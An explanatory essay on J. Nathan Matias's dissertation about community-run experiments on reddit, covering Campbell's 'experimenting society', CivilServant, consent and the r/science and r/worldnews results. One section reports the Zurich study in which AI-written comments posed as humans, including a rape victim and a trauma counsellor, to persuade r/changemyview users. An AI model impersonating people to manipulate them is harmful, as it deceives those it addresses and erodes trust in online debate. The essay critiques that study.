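# J. Nathan Matias's Dissertation "Governing Human and Machine Behavior in an Experimenting Society"

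## What does the dissertation argue, and what does it take from Donald Campbell?

*Governing Human and Machine Behavior in an Experimenting Society* (2017) is J. Nathan Matias's 206-page doctoral thesis, which he wrote at the MIT Media Lab under the supervision of Ethan Zuckerman. The Media Lab's defense announcement, *J. Nathan Matias Dissertation Defense*, lists Tarleton Gillespie, a Microsoft researcher who studies platforms, and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, a Princeton psychologist, as the other committee members.

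The thesis is about who should test the rules and algorithms that shape life online. Matias writes that to govern wisely, "we need to remake large-scale social experiments to follow ..." This means that the people who live under a rule or an algorithm should help decide what to test, see the results and be free to dispute them. Matias spent time with hundreds of communities on reddit to learn how they govern themselves. Matias also built CivilServant, software that some of those communities used to test their own responses to harassment and misinformation. Merry Mou contributed to the software, according to the Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025).

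The title takes the term "experimenting society" from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who used it for a society that tries out policies, tests their effects and changes course based on the evidence. Campbell worried about whether such a society could also be what the philosopher Karl Popper called an open society, in which the public can evaluate and criticize those who govern. Matias applies Campbell's concern about government programs to internet platforms.

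### Trials, subreddits and platforms that govern

A randomized trial assigns cases by chance to an intervention or a comparison group. Suppose the people running a discussion site want to know whether displaying the rules reduces insults. If they display the rules wherever they expect trouble, those discussions will probably have more insults than the rest, and the rules will look harmful even if they help. They can avoid this problem by tossing a coin for each discussion. With enough discussions, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so the organizers can attribute any difference that is too large to be due to chance to the display of the rules.

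Reddit is a site where users post links and text, vote them up or down, and comment. An algorithm uses the votes to set how prominently each item appears. The site consists of topical communities called subreddits, written r/name, each with its own rules and its own moderators, the volunteers who set and enforce those rules. One very large subreddit, r/worldnews, had 14 million subscribers and 70 moderators in October 2017, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions*. Matias (2016) observed in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* that moderators have to satisfy the company that runs Reddit, their community and their fellow moderators, sometimes all at once.

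Technology platforms also run experiments. MIT Comparative Media Studies, announcing a talk that Matias gave in February 2017, said that platforms run hundreds of undisclosed experiments on pricing and advertising per day. Stuart Geiger, a researcher who studies online communities, compared this kind of work to governing in a 2015 workshop paper that asked whether Facebook has civil servants. Modern states learned to manage populations by counting and studying them, and they employed trained officials to do it. Platform researchers similarly measure how millions of people behave, then advise on changes meant to alter that behavior. Unlike platform researchers, however, government officials answer indirectly to voters.

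Many people first noticed this kind of power in 2014, when researchers at Facebook and Cornell published an experiment on the emotions of almost 700,000 users. Facebook had shown some users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones, and the researchers found that the tone of the users' own posts changed very slightly. Critics attacked the company for not telling people they were in an experiment. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, replied that this was the ongoing research companies do to test products, as The Hedgehog Review's *Too Much Information* (2015) recounts.

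One reasonable defense of Facebook draws on the "A/B illusion", which the legal scholar Michelle Meyer and a co-author describe in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, an essay excerpted by The Living Library. People object when a company compares version A with version B, but not when it imposes A on everyone, though nobody knows what A does either. Matias agrees with much of this. *The Obligation To Experiment* (Ko, Mou and Matias, 2016) argued that companies should test the effects of what they do. Its example was Instagram, which restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders in 2012. Later research suggested that the restriction may have made the problem worse. Matias does not want companies to run fewer experiments, but disagrees with them over who chooses the experiments and who gets to see and question the results.

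### From the factory to Head Start

That disagreement is older than the internet, and the dissertation's history of it begins in the factory. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Taylor and his followers timed workers' movements, worked out what they thought was the best way to do each job, and had managers enforce it. They called this scientific management, and unions fought it. Robert Valentine, an industrial consultant in Boston, tried to find terms both sides could accept. Valentine thought efficiency depended on "organized consent," meaning that workers had to agree to the new methods as a group, through their own organizations, and keep agreeing as the methods changed.

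Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who had left Nazi Germany, turned the idea into experiments. From 1939, he and several younger colleagues worked at the Harwood company's pajama factory in Virginia, where groups of workers discussed and voted on changes to their own work. In the best-known study, which Lester Coch and John French published in 1948, management simply told one group that its job and piece rate would change. Output fell and stayed down, and 17 percent of the group quit within forty days. In two other groups, every worker helped plan the change, and output soon recovered and then passed its old level.

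This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the workers were not randomly assigned to them. The political lesson is also less comfortable than it looks, because management had already decided that the jobs would change. Participation made the workers more willing to go along, which is useful to an employer whether or not the workers gain any power. Anyone who cites Harwood as a model of democracy has to explain what the workers could have refused.

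The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the rise of fascism and the Second World War moved Popper to write about the origins of totalitarianism. In that work, he contrasted two kinds of social engineer. The utopian engineer redesigns a whole society from a blueprint. So much changes at once that nobody can tell which change caused what, and the planner has a strong incentive to silence people who complain. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* summarizes the piecemeal engineer's method as making small adjustments, learning from the results and adjusting again. Popper's argument is about both knowledge and freedom, because a government can correct its errors only if people can point them out.

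By the late 1960s the United States had something close to piecemeal engineering on a national scale. The antipoverty programs of the Johnson years included money for evaluation, and in *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) took this as a sign that the country was ready to test reforms and keep or drop them based on their effects. A fight then broke out over Head Start, the preschool program for poor children. A government-funded evaluation compared children in the first three grades who had attended Head Start with children who had not, using statistical adjustment to make the two groups comparable.

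Campbell and a colleague, Albert Erlebacher, thought the study was "much worse than nothing". The comparison children came from a population that was generally better off. The measures used to adjust for this were imperfect, so the adjustment removed only part of the gap, and the rest looked like an effect of the program. On this account, Head Start would have looked harmful even if it had done nothing. Campbell proposed checking the method by applying the same adjustment to two groups that had both gone without Head Start but differed in social background. If the method worked, the difference between them should fall to zero. He also conceded that most evaluation specialists disagreed with him and considered the study, despite its faults, much better than nothing.

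Walter Williams, who had worked on research at the federal antipoverty agency behind the evaluation, wanted to give government analysts more power so that evidence would have more influence on decisions. His proposal is an understandable response to officials who ignore research, but it gives more authority to the people whose methods were in dispute, and Campbell took the opposite approach.

### Campbell's answer

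Campbell's *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991) had circulated as a draft since 1971. It says an experimenting society would be honest, undogmatic, decentralized and open to challenge, and states without qualification that it would be an open society in Popper's sense. A later version, published in 1998, instead asks whether the open society can be an experimenting society. That version first gives reasons to think the two are incompatible, according to the summary on AcaWiki's page *The Experimenting Society*, which is tagged as reading for Matias's general exams.

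The main reason for doubt came from Janousek, a critic writing from the standpoint of humanistic socialism. Janousek argued that assigning citizens to treatments at random treats them as passive recipients, when they should be directing their own society. Campbell accepted much of this. He admitted that trials work best where the experimenter has complete control over people, as in prisons and armies, and where the participants do not know that a trial is under way. Both conditions violate the ideals he had just listed. But he replied that taking part in a policy experiment is "more akin to participating in democratic political decision making" than to being a subject in a psychology laboratory. Policy experiments should therefore use no procedure that would be unacceptable in the ordinary business of government, which ruled out deception.

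Campbell acknowledged that letting people decline a treatment makes its effect harder to detect. One of his examples is a study that offered a project lawyer to a random sample of arrested juveniles, of whom only 60 percent accepted. Comparing those who accepted with those who received no offer would be misleading, because the two groups may already differ in other ways. The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered a lawyer and everyone who was not, but including those who declined dilutes the result. If a lawyer improved the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points for those who accepted, the difference between the two full groups would be only 12 points (0.6 × 20), which a small study could easily miss. Campbell thought a democratic society has to accept such losses and try to make up for them in other ways.

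Campbell also proposed to stop relying on single studies. Different places would try different programs, and a town that wanted to borrow another town's idea would test it again at home. Campbell called this "contagious cross-validation". According to AcaWiki, he had in mind a hundred local experiments in five years and a community of social scientists who knew them all and had reanalyzed one another's data. Government would take its advice from the consensus of that community. For large national evaluations, the 1971 paper proposed splitting the work between two contractors who would make decisions independently. Campbell guessed that this would add 25 to 50 percent to the budget and thought it worth the money.

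Campbell also wanted people without credentials to be able to argue back. He thought that people who know a place well are the best judges of whether another explanation fits the data, and that they need the confidence and opportunity to contradict the professionals in public. Participants would be "co-owners" of the findings and could use them in political debates. Researchers would only report what a program had done and leave the choice of programs to politics. Campbell considered having a board of experts combine all the evidence and make the decisions, but rejected the idea as "a social science priesthood". He never fully made up his mind about his own proposal, and he ended the 1971 paper by asking whether anyone should want "this monster of measurement and experimentation".

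### The argument, and the step that needs most support

With this history in place, Matias's case can be set out as a short argument:

1. Platforms observe and change the behavior of billions of people, and this is a form of governing.
2. Good intentions and expert judgment do not reliably show whether an intervention helps or harms, so those who govern should test what they do.
3. Experiments give power to whoever controls them. If companies or experts control them alone, the public cannot properly evaluate or criticize how it is governed.
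4. Campbell described a way of experimenting that is open to such criticism, in which communities run local trials, check one another's findings and argue about what they mean.
5. Software now makes Campbell's way practical, at least for communities that live online.
6. Therefore communities should be able to run and question experiments on the human and machine behavior that affects them.

Someone could object to the word "governing" and still accept most of this, since power over people calls for scrutiny whatever it is called. The claim about software is harder to accept. Campbell's ideas had decades to catch on. Randomized trials did become more common in American government, and in 2002 the Department of Education set up an institute largely to run them. But PA Times' *Should Policy Research Increase the Use of Experimental Research?* still describes experiments as rare in policy research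 and mostly confined to social policy and education, and the network of towns testing one another's ideas never appeared. Software may well remove the obstacle if it was cost, but is less likely to if it was politics.

Matias seems to see cost as the obstacle to Campbell's plan to place researchers in towns across the country and have them challenge one another's findings. Matias brought up the plan in October 2017 when asked about communities that do not want to change. According to Joho the Blog, which warns that it paraphrases, Matias then explained that this was before the personal computer and that "now it's far more feasible."

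Campbell's own figures lend this some support. In 1971 he estimated that interviewing a thousand people in a program area and a thousand in a comparison area would cost about $200,000 a year. Another study lost touch with 21 percent of its treated group and 37 percent of its comparison group, which is enough to spoil a result. A planned trial at a veterans' halfway house ran into difficulty over how to randomize when three to five beds had to be filled every week. On reddit these difficulties shrink or disappear, because the site already records posts, comments and votes, and a program can randomly assign each new discussion the moment it appears. The number of experiments companies run also suggests that each one is inexpensive. According to MIT CSAIL's *Governing Human and Machine Behavior in an Experimenting Society*, the announcement of a later talk by Matias, experimentation systems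 manage tens of thousands of behavioral studies a year.

But Campbell saw cost as only part of the problem. He thought that officials feared evaluation because it could expose them, and that anyone who wanted a new program adopted had to exaggerate its promise, which made an honest test a threat. He called this "the overadvocacy trap". Software does not remove it, since a moderator who has fought for a rule may be no keener than a mayor to learn that the rule does not work. Matias said in the same October talk that CivilServant worked with communities that wanted its help, which are presumably the ones least afraid of the results. Moderators also have less power than a company, which can experiment on its own ranking algorithm, while they can vary only what the company lets them change. And cheap data can narrow the questions people ask. A log records how many comments moderators removed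 but not whether members feel fairly treated, which is the kind of question Campbell wanted evaluators to ask people.

Besides the remark about computers, Matias offers a working example. Matias and Mou report in *CivilServant* (2018) that subreddits ran experiments with the software and debated the results in public, and that the findings informed moderators' practices and led to replications. This is good evidence that community-led experiments are possible. It is much weaker evidence that they will spread, because these communities had a researcher from MIT working alongside them, and two case studies are far fewer than Campbell's hundred.

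## How does a community run its own experiment, and who consents?

Moderators can run experiments on reddit because the company leaves most of the daily governing to them. Matias studied this arrangement when it broke down. In July 2015 the company dismissed an employee who had helped moderators run live question-and-answer sessions with notable people on r/IamA. The subreddit's moderators were in the middle of a session when they found out, and they closed the subreddit while they decided what to do. The "reddit blackout" spread to more than 2,200 subreddits. The company, which was losing advertising revenue, gave in to the moderators' demands within hours. Its chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week later.

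Matias had begun fieldwork on the site the month before. He interviewed 14 moderators, including some on each side of the blackout. He also collected statements from over 200 subreddits that joined and over 100 discussions in subreddits that stayed out, and analyzed who held moderator positions across all 52,735 active subreddits. Moderators of subreddits accused of hate speech declined to talk to him, which leaves a gap because they have the same powers as other moderators.

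Other scholars had described moderators as unpaid workers, civic leaders or an oligarchy. Matias thought each description covered only one of the parties that moderators have to satisfy. The blackout strained moderators' relations with all of these parties. Many moderators asked their members to vote on whether to join, and many followed the result. But when one subreddit in a larger network voted to join, moderators at the center of the network called the vote the work of a "rogue faction" and ignored it. Another moderator described voting as a way to distract members while the moderators conferred. Some communities removed moderators who had joined the blackout without asking members.

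### What moderators can do without the company

Since 2008 reddit has let users create subreddits, remove posts and ban people. Moderators can pin a comment, called a sticky comment, to the top of a discussion. They can also give some of their powers to an automated account. Reddit's programming interface lets outside software read the site and act on it, so such an account can see new posts and comments almost as soon as they appear. This gives moderators something to vary and a record of what happened next, both of which an experiment needs.

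The software records the people who comment but not those who only read. In the r/worldnews study, Matias could not observe individual votes or look inside reddit's ranking algorithm, as he explains in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (2023).

### From a question to a debriefing

Suppose moderators want to know whether a sticky comment listing the rules makes people more likely to follow them. They first have to agree with the researchers on the wording, the discussions to include and the outcome to measure. For the r/worldnews study, Matias spent hours over several months talking with dozens of community leaders, and the moderators drew up the list of news sites to include. Matias also pre-registered the main analysis, writing it down before knowing the results. This stops researchers from trying one calculation after another until something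 looks impressive.

The moderators then grant permissions to an account called CivilServantBot, and the researchers put the study's settings in a text file. According to the Citizens and Technology Lab, the software queries reddit at regular intervals and stores the results in a database. When it detects a new post, it randomly assigns the discussion to get either the sticky comment or nothing. If the discussion is assigned the comment, the bot posts the rules at the top.

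The software assigns discussions in blocks. With a block of 12, it can post the rules in exactly six discussions, chosen at random, before starting the next block. Twelve separate coin tosses would split six and six less than a quarter of the time, and a run of heads could put most of the comments with the rules on one unusual day. The r/worldnews study had two different messages and a comparison group, so each block of 12 contained four discussions of each kind. When a software error prevented full data collection in a block, Matias dropped the whole block, which kept the three groups the same size.

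For the rules comment, the outcome is whether moderators later remove a comment for breaking the rules, so the people who want the answer also produce the data. A moderator who sees the rules at the top of a discussion might enforce them more strictly there, or more leniently in the hope that the experiment will succeed. When the moderators of r/science ran such a study in 2016, they adjusted their community's code so that they couldn't see which discussions had received the rules (Matias, 2016, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*). About 1,200 volunteers were reviewing comments, so asking each of them to be impartial would not have been enough.

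When the study ends, researchers analyze the data and debrief the community by publishing the methods and results and discussing them with anyone who turns up. The moderators decide what to do about the rules comment, but they could not start a study alone. CivilServant's *About us* expressed the hope that any community would one day be able to set up its own experiment, but at the time interested moderators had to contact Matias.

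### The safeguards

Matias and Mou limited the studies to routine interventions that moderators make anyway, and did not work with high-risk communities. MIT's ethics board gave standing approval for a defined class of studies. The moderators had to agree to each study and could remove the bot at any time without the researchers' cooperation, because reddit lets senior moderators dismiss junior ones, including the bot.

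These limits can exclude a community in serious trouble, which may need evidence more than r/science does and may need to try something that is not routine. Still, a researcher who is asking for trust on behalf of millions of people has good reason to start with interventions that would be unremarkable without the experiment.

### Can moderators consent for millions?

MIT's board waived individual consent. For that reason, Matias writes, he "also sought and received community consent". In practice, the moderators gave this consent, though r/science alone had 13.5 million subscribers.

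Nobody asked the subscribers individually for consent, which would have been hard to do. A sticky comment appears to everyone who opens the discussion, so the bot cannot show it only to people who have agreed, and nobody knows in advance who will come. A notice asking for consent would also appear in the same place as the rules and might change behavior more than the rules do.

One can also reasonably argue that the moderators' agreement is enough, because they could have posted the rules in every discussion, or in none, without asking anyone. The experiment adds only random assignment and a record. If members accept that moderators may post rules everywhere, it is hard to see what they lose when the rules appear in half the discussions.

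I think the difficulty lies in the record.

A town council may change a speed limit without asking each driver, but that does not obviously entitle it to enroll the drivers in a university's research. Campbell compared policy experiments to democratic politics, but the comparison is weaker on reddit, where most members never chose their moderators. Existing moderators control new appointments. In one popular subreddit, they received 600 applications, interviewed 60 people, and chose from that group. Some subreddits hold elections, though moderators may still screen the candidates. Only the company or a more senior moderator can formally remove a moderator.

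Members can still put pressure on moderators. Matias describes a user who suspected the moderators of a large technology subreddit of censoring political discussion. The user analyzed the subreddit's history and charted a sharp cutoff in posts about surveillance. After press coverage and a sanction from Reddit, the subreddit announced that the moderators responsible had left. Campbell hoped for this kind of public challenge, but it took a scandal, and few members will put in that much effort to challenge a sticky comment.

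Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which Matias and Mou cite, offers a way to judge how much power members had. Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programs, ranked participation on eight rungs:

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, where officials try to win people over or "cure" them.
- Informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism, because people can hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say.
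- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control, at the top, where people share decisions or make them.

The moderators in a CivilServant study reach at least partnership on Arnstein's ladder, since they help choose the question and can stop the experiment. Ordinary members are much lower, since most of them have no say while the study runs. The debriefing informs them and lets them object, which puts them on the middle rungs unless the moderators promise to follow their verdict. A vote beforehand would raise them higher, but the blackout showed how few people may notice a vote and how easily outsiders might sway it. Members can also leave and start a rival subreddit, a power that the ladder does not measure. Still, "moderator-led" would often be a more accurate name than "community-led".

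### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview without asking even the moderators for consent. People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers used AI to write comments there under accounts that appeared to belong to people. They found the AI three to six times as successful as humans at changing minds, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

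The researchers told the moderators only afterward. In April 2025 the moderators informed the community in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) and listed some of the identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also used another AI model to infer the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the people they were trying to persuade. They apologized for breaking the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked each comment for harm.

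They also said that their ethics committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical (Ho, 2025). Matias's studies also had a waiver of individual consent, so the waiver does not distinguish the two cases. CivilServant's bot posted openly, did things that moderators already did, and had their permission. The Zurich accounts deceived people about who was speaking, and the moderators there wrote that they would have declined if asked. Asking for community consent would have stopped that experiment or forced the researchers to override an explicit refusal.

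The moderators also criticized a provision that let researchers apply for approval of a group of studies before defining each one. They said the Zurich team had switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without returning to the ethics commission. MIT's standing approval for CivilServant carries some of the same risk, because a board that approves a class of studies does not examine every detail of each one. The risk is smaller if the class is narrow and someone outside the research team has to approve each design, as moderators did for CivilServant.

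The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators had asked the university to require explicit permission from moderators in future. The ethics commission promised stricter scrutiny, including "coordination with communities prior to experimental studies". This is a weaker commitment, because researchers can coordinate with people without giving them a veto. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment either and was preparing formal legal demands.

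The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that the outrage was understandable because nobody had asked people for their consent. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but described a wider range of harms. They argued that the researchers had failed the people the AI may have manipulated, the marginalized groups it impersonated, the subreddit as a forum for civil debate, and other researchers who depend on public trust. Individual consent would address only some of these harms. Even if everyone the AI replied to had agreed, other members would have had reason to wonder whether a human had written what they were reading.

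Permission from moderators adds a check on researchers, but it does not make deception harmless. If the moderators had secretly agreed to the Zurich study, members would still have confided in a fictional rape survivor.

### Asking communities and individuals

Later work treats communities themselves as something research can harm. For *Beyond the Individual* (2025), Zent, Yong and colleagues held nine workshops with people from four online communities, including Wikipedia and r/AskHistorians. They concluded that researchers should engage more directly with the communities they study. CivilServant grew into the Citizens and Technology Lab (CAT Lab) at Cornell, whose research director, Sarah Gilbert, helped organize *Context Matters*, a workshop on the same problem. Its proposal argued that ethics review centered on individuals does not fully address research on online communities.

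Matias and a colleague also worked on how to give individuals a choice when moderators have consented for them. They built software that messages each participant after a study with a link to a page showing what the researchers did and what data they collected. The participant can then have the data removed. This goes further than a public debriefing, which many participants will never see.

They tried it in 2020 on a large feminist discussion community on Reddit. Community representatives had attended a day-long workshop, helped design the study over several months and approved it before the university ethics boards reviewed it. The experiment sent private messages to randomly chosen first-time commenters. The debriefing message reached 1,177 of the 1,342 participants. Ten logged in and three opted out. So few may have responded because people did not mind, or because they never read the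 message. Removing someone's data also doesn't undo the experience of being in the experiment.

Community consent is even harder to get when there is no community to ask. Matias and colleagues used the same software to study Twitter users who had received copyright notices and had no moderators or organization to speak for them. The study reached 3,631 accounts, of which three logged in and one opted out. Participants could influence the research only after it was over.

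On reddit, 22 people also replied to the debriefing message. Some thanked the researchers and others swore at them. Many addressed the moderators, not distinguishing them from the researchers, and several complained that the moderators had banned them. The researchers had decided not to give people who came to disrupt the community a say in the study's design, which is defensible when the aim is to protect that community from harassment. But some of the feminists in the study also disagreed with the moderators' politics. They could opt out and withdraw their data, but the moderators who had consented on their behalf kept their positions.

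## What did the r/science and r/worldnews experiments find?

The moderators of r/science came up with their own experiment to test whether posting the rules at the top of a discussion would help newcomers follow them. Studies of littering and of smoking in hotel rooms gave some reason to expect this, because signs tell people what others will accept. But a list of prohibitions might also discourage people from commenting, or it might encourage those who like a well-run discussion, as one laboratory study of news comments had found.

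The experiment ran for 29 days, from August 25 to September 23, 2016. CivilServant's message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators. About half of the 2,190 discussions in the study got no message, and Matias compared them with those that did. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* wrongly gives the impression that the rules appeared on all 2,190.

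The main results, which Matias published in 2019, cover 18,264 comments by newcomers, people commenting on r/science for the first time. Without the rules, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5 percent chance of complying, meaning that moderators let it stay. The rules raised this by a little over 8 percentage points, to about 61 percent. They also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average.

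These two effects can leave moderators with more comments to remove. Suppose newcomers would have written 100 comments without the rules, of which moderators would have kept about 52 and removed about 48. With the rules, newcomers write 170 comments, of which moderators keep about 104 and remove about 66. The number of acceptable comments doubles, but removals also rise by about 40 percent.

### Why the first report gave a smaller increase

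In October 2016, Matias (2016) had told r/science that posting a message with the rules increased newcomers' comments by only 38.1 percent. That analysis covered 2,214 posts, including 24 AMAs ("ask me anything" sessions), in which scientists answer readers' questions. The message reduced newcomers' comments by 65.5 percent in the AMAs but increased them by 59 percent in the other 2,190 posts.

The 24 AMAs mattered so much because AMAs attract many comments. The first report included 20,385 newcomer comments, and the 2019 paper, which leaves out the AMAs, included 18,264. If the AMAs account for the difference, about 1 percent of the posts received about 10 percent of the comments. The 38.1 percent figure averages a large increase in ordinary discussions with a large decrease in a few crowded ones, so it doesn't represent the effect in either. Matias also improved the analysis before publication,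 which presumably explains why the increase is now 70 percent rather than 59.

Matias hadn't expected the AMAs to differ, and separated them from the other posts only after seeing the results. The AMAs had a different message, which r/science was already using, so the experiment had tested two interventions. Without that difference, separating the AMAs just because they skewed the average would be worrying. CivilServant had also randomized the AMAs separately from the other posts, so each comparison is fair on its own.

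The decrease is uncertain because the experiment included only 24 AMAs. Matias suggested several explanations for it. The AMA message was longer, so it pushed the comments further down the screen. It also told students and academics how to display their credentials, which may have made other people feel that r/science was not for them. Finally, it may have discouraged people who comment on busy threads mainly to collect votes, in which case fewer comments could mean a better discussion.

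### What the r/science result leaves open

The software recorded only people who commented, so Matias could not tell whether the rules changed how people behaved or who took part. In the example above, the 70 extra comments could account for the whole improvement if about 52 of them complied and the original 100 complied at the same rate as before. According to Inverse, Matias has suggested that the reminder makes newcomers more comfortable joining in because it shows that the group has norms. That would fit a change in who comments at least as well as a change in behavior.

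Moderators may not care which explanation is right, since the discussion improves either way. The difference matters more to anyone who cites the study as evidence that people who harass others can learn to stop.

The study also counts all removals equally, whether of a meme or a threat, and the rules might have reduced memes without reducing threats. So the experiment is good evidence that posting rules increases compliance with r/science's rules as a whole, but much weaker evidence about harassment.

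A higher rate of compliance doesn't mean less work for moderators. In the first report, Matias found that the rules increased the total number of comments removed, from both newcomers and regulars, by 36.1 percent in ordinary discussions. That total includes comments that reddit's automatic filter removed, so the moderators' own work may have increased by less.

### Can checking a story help it spread?

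Readers of r/worldnews kept complaining about sensational headlines and unreliable stories from a few news sites, mostly British and Australian tabloids. The moderators' list of these sites included the Daily Mail, the Sun and the New York Post. Links to the listed sites made up about 2.4 percent of the 914 articles that people submitted each day. Moderators removed more than half of these links, but sometimes only after several hours. The sites also published ordinary news that the subreddit allowed.

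One answer was to ask readers to check the stories. The moderators and Matias worried that this would bring the stories more attention. A reader who doubted a story could post a link to better evidence, and other people could reply. If reddit's ranking algorithm counted comments as a sign of popularity, it would move the story up the page, where more people would see it and comment, moving it up again. A long discussion might also lead readers to assume the story was important and vote for it. Reddit's published source code ranked posts by votes and age, not comments, but it was incomplete and out of date.

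The same connection could also help moderators. If readers' behavior affects the algorithm, moderators can change what the algorithm does by changing what readers do, even though they cannot change its code. In *Nudging Algorithms by Influencing Human Behavior* (2020), Matias calls this an "AI nudge". The word "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who used it for ways of steering people's choices without restricting them.

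The experiment began on November 27, 2016. CivilServant randomly assigned each link from the listed sites to one of three groups:

- No message.
- A fact-checking message, which asked readers to look into the story and post links to further evidence.
- A voting message, which asked for the same thing and added that readers could downvote the article if they couldn't verify its claims.

Matias predicted that the fact-checking message would move articles up the rankings and that the voting message might limit the rise.

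### Readers did post more links

Matias first analyzed the results in January 2017, using 840 posts. Without a message, about 3.5 percent of comments included a link to evidence. The fact-checking message raised that share by 1.28 percentage points and the voting message by 1.47. The number of comments with links in each discussion roughly doubled. Nieman Lab (2017) also quotes a 201 percent increase, which would mean the number tripled, but the model behind the figure gives 2.01 times the original rate.

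In the 2023 paper, which covers 1,104 discussions, Matias again found that both messages made comments more likely to include links (p = 0.003 for the fact-checking message and 0.032 for the voting message). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the message had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

Matias did not assess the quality of the links, so the results don't show how well commenters checked the stories. He did exclude links that led only to other reddit discussions or to certain image sites. In the January data, the people who had submitted the articles wrote 81 of the 930 comments with links that moderators allowed. Some may have been correcting their own submissions, and others defending them.

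### What happened to the rankings

In January 2017, Matias lacked the ranking data he had planned to use, because the software had collected only the top 100 posts. He instead used each post's score, which depends on upvotes and downvotes and helps determine its rank. The fact-checking message roughly halved the predicted score after 24 hours, from 103 to 51, the opposite of what he had expected. The voting message had no statistically significant effect on the score.

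Matias suggested to Nieman Lab that some readers may have disliked moderators telling them to downvote and done the opposite, which psychologists call reactance. This is a guess, because he could not see individual votes.

The halved score applies only to posts after December 6, when reddit changed how it calculated scores. Among the 144 posts from before the change, articles with the fact-checking message scored about eleven times as high as those without one, so the fear looked justified. Matias could not prove that reddit's change caused the reversal, because the early sample was small and readers may have needed time to get used to the messages. If the change did cause it, the same message can help or hurt an unreliable story depending on how reddit calculates scores, which the company may change without warning moderators.

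For the 2023 paper, Matias had rankings of the top 300 posts, but only from January 13, 2017, and only for 516 articles. He ran his pre-registered test, which compared the highest position each article reached in its first seven hours, and found no clear effect for either message (p = 0.079 for the fact-checking message and 0.187 for the voting message). The paper's methods section gives slightly different p-values, 0.088 and 0.193, which lead to the same conclusion.

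Matias thought the test had probably failed because articles in a ranking compete with one another. If a message pushes one tabloid story down, other stories move up, including some in the comparison group. He therefore tried an exploratory analysis, which estimated the following model for each article's position at time *t*:

Position*ₜ* = α + β₁TA + β₂TB + β₃P*ₜ* + β₄SA*ₜ* + β₅SB*ₜ* + ε

TA and TB indicate whether the article had the fact-checking message or the voting message, and P*ₜ* indicates whether moderators had left it up. SA*ₜ* and SB*ₜ* count the other articles in the ranking that had each message, to adjust for competition between articles. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ estimate how far each message moved an article, α is a baseline, and ε is the error term. Matias fitted the model 105 times, once for every four minutes of the seven hours.

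The fact-checking message lowered articles by an average of up to 25 positions out of 300. The effect was too small to detect at first, grew quickly over the first hour, peaked soon afterward and then faded. Reddit's first page usually shows fewer than ten articles, so a drop of 25 would hide a story from most readers. The voting message had no discernible effect on rankings.

### How much the exploratory result is worth

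Matias chose the exploratory analysis only after the planned test had found nothing clear, so it lacks the protection of pre-registration. It also found an effect opposite to the one he predicted. The figure of 25 comes from the moment with the largest effect. Each of the 105 estimates contains some error, so the largest is probably an overestimate.

The result is still worth taking seriously, because competition between articles is a problem that the planned test did not account for. Votes are also a plausible mechanism, since articles with the fact-checking message got lower scores and the published code ranks posts by score. But the score analysis was exploratory too. It also found lower scores in the voting group, where the rankings did not clearly fall, so votes don't fully explain the result.

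The messages very probably made comments more likely to include links. The fact-checking message may well have also lowered the rankings after December 6, but the size of the drop is uncertain. According to Nieman Lab, Matias said in 2017 that the experiment had proved the power of the AI nudge, a stronger claim than the later paper can support. A new experiment that specified the four-minute analysis in advance would be a much better test.

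The failed test also does not rule out the original fear that fact-checking could promote a story, because a result that is not statistically significant is compatible with a small effect in either direction. Moderators can reasonably say that they saw no sign of such promotion in the later data, but not that it can never happen. Matias also warns that the effect depends on what else people are posting, that other platforms use different algorithms, and that people who know about the findings might try to defeat the intervention.

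### Did the messages increase comments or reduce them?

The two accounts of the experiment differ on whether the messages increased the total number of comments. In January 2017, Matias said that they increased comments of every kind, which was why the number of comments with links had grown faster than their share. In the 2023 paper, discussions averaged 12 comments with the fact-checking message, 22 with the voting message, and 61 with no message.

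The dates probably explain much of the difference. The January analysis of comments included the 144 posts from before December 6, when articles with the fact-checking message had much higher scores and probably attracted more comments. The paper leaves those posts out and adds about 400 later ones. A few very popular discussions can also change an average a lot when most are short. The anonymized data are public, so anyone could check this explanation.

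The disagreement matters because the share of comments with links can rise while the number of such comments falls. If discussions without a message had five times as many comments, the fact-checking message would have had to raise that share fivefold to produce as many comments with links. In January, the share had risen only from about 3.5 to 4.8 percent. So the doubling probably does not hold in the later data, and discussions with the message may have had fewer links in total.

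Matias estimates that encouraging fact-checking could lead to 27 more comments with links per day, out of 494. This estimate holds only if discussions stay equally busy, but they apparently received fewer comments. That is not necessarily a failure, because when an unreliable story falls in the rankings, fewer people see it and comment on it, which is what the moderators wanted.

### What the communities did with the evidence

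Matias and Mou report that the experiments informed community policies and moderators' practices. "Informed" could mean that moderators adopted a message because of the results, or only that someone mentioned the results while arguing about a policy. The first would be much better evidence that experiments help communities govern themselves.

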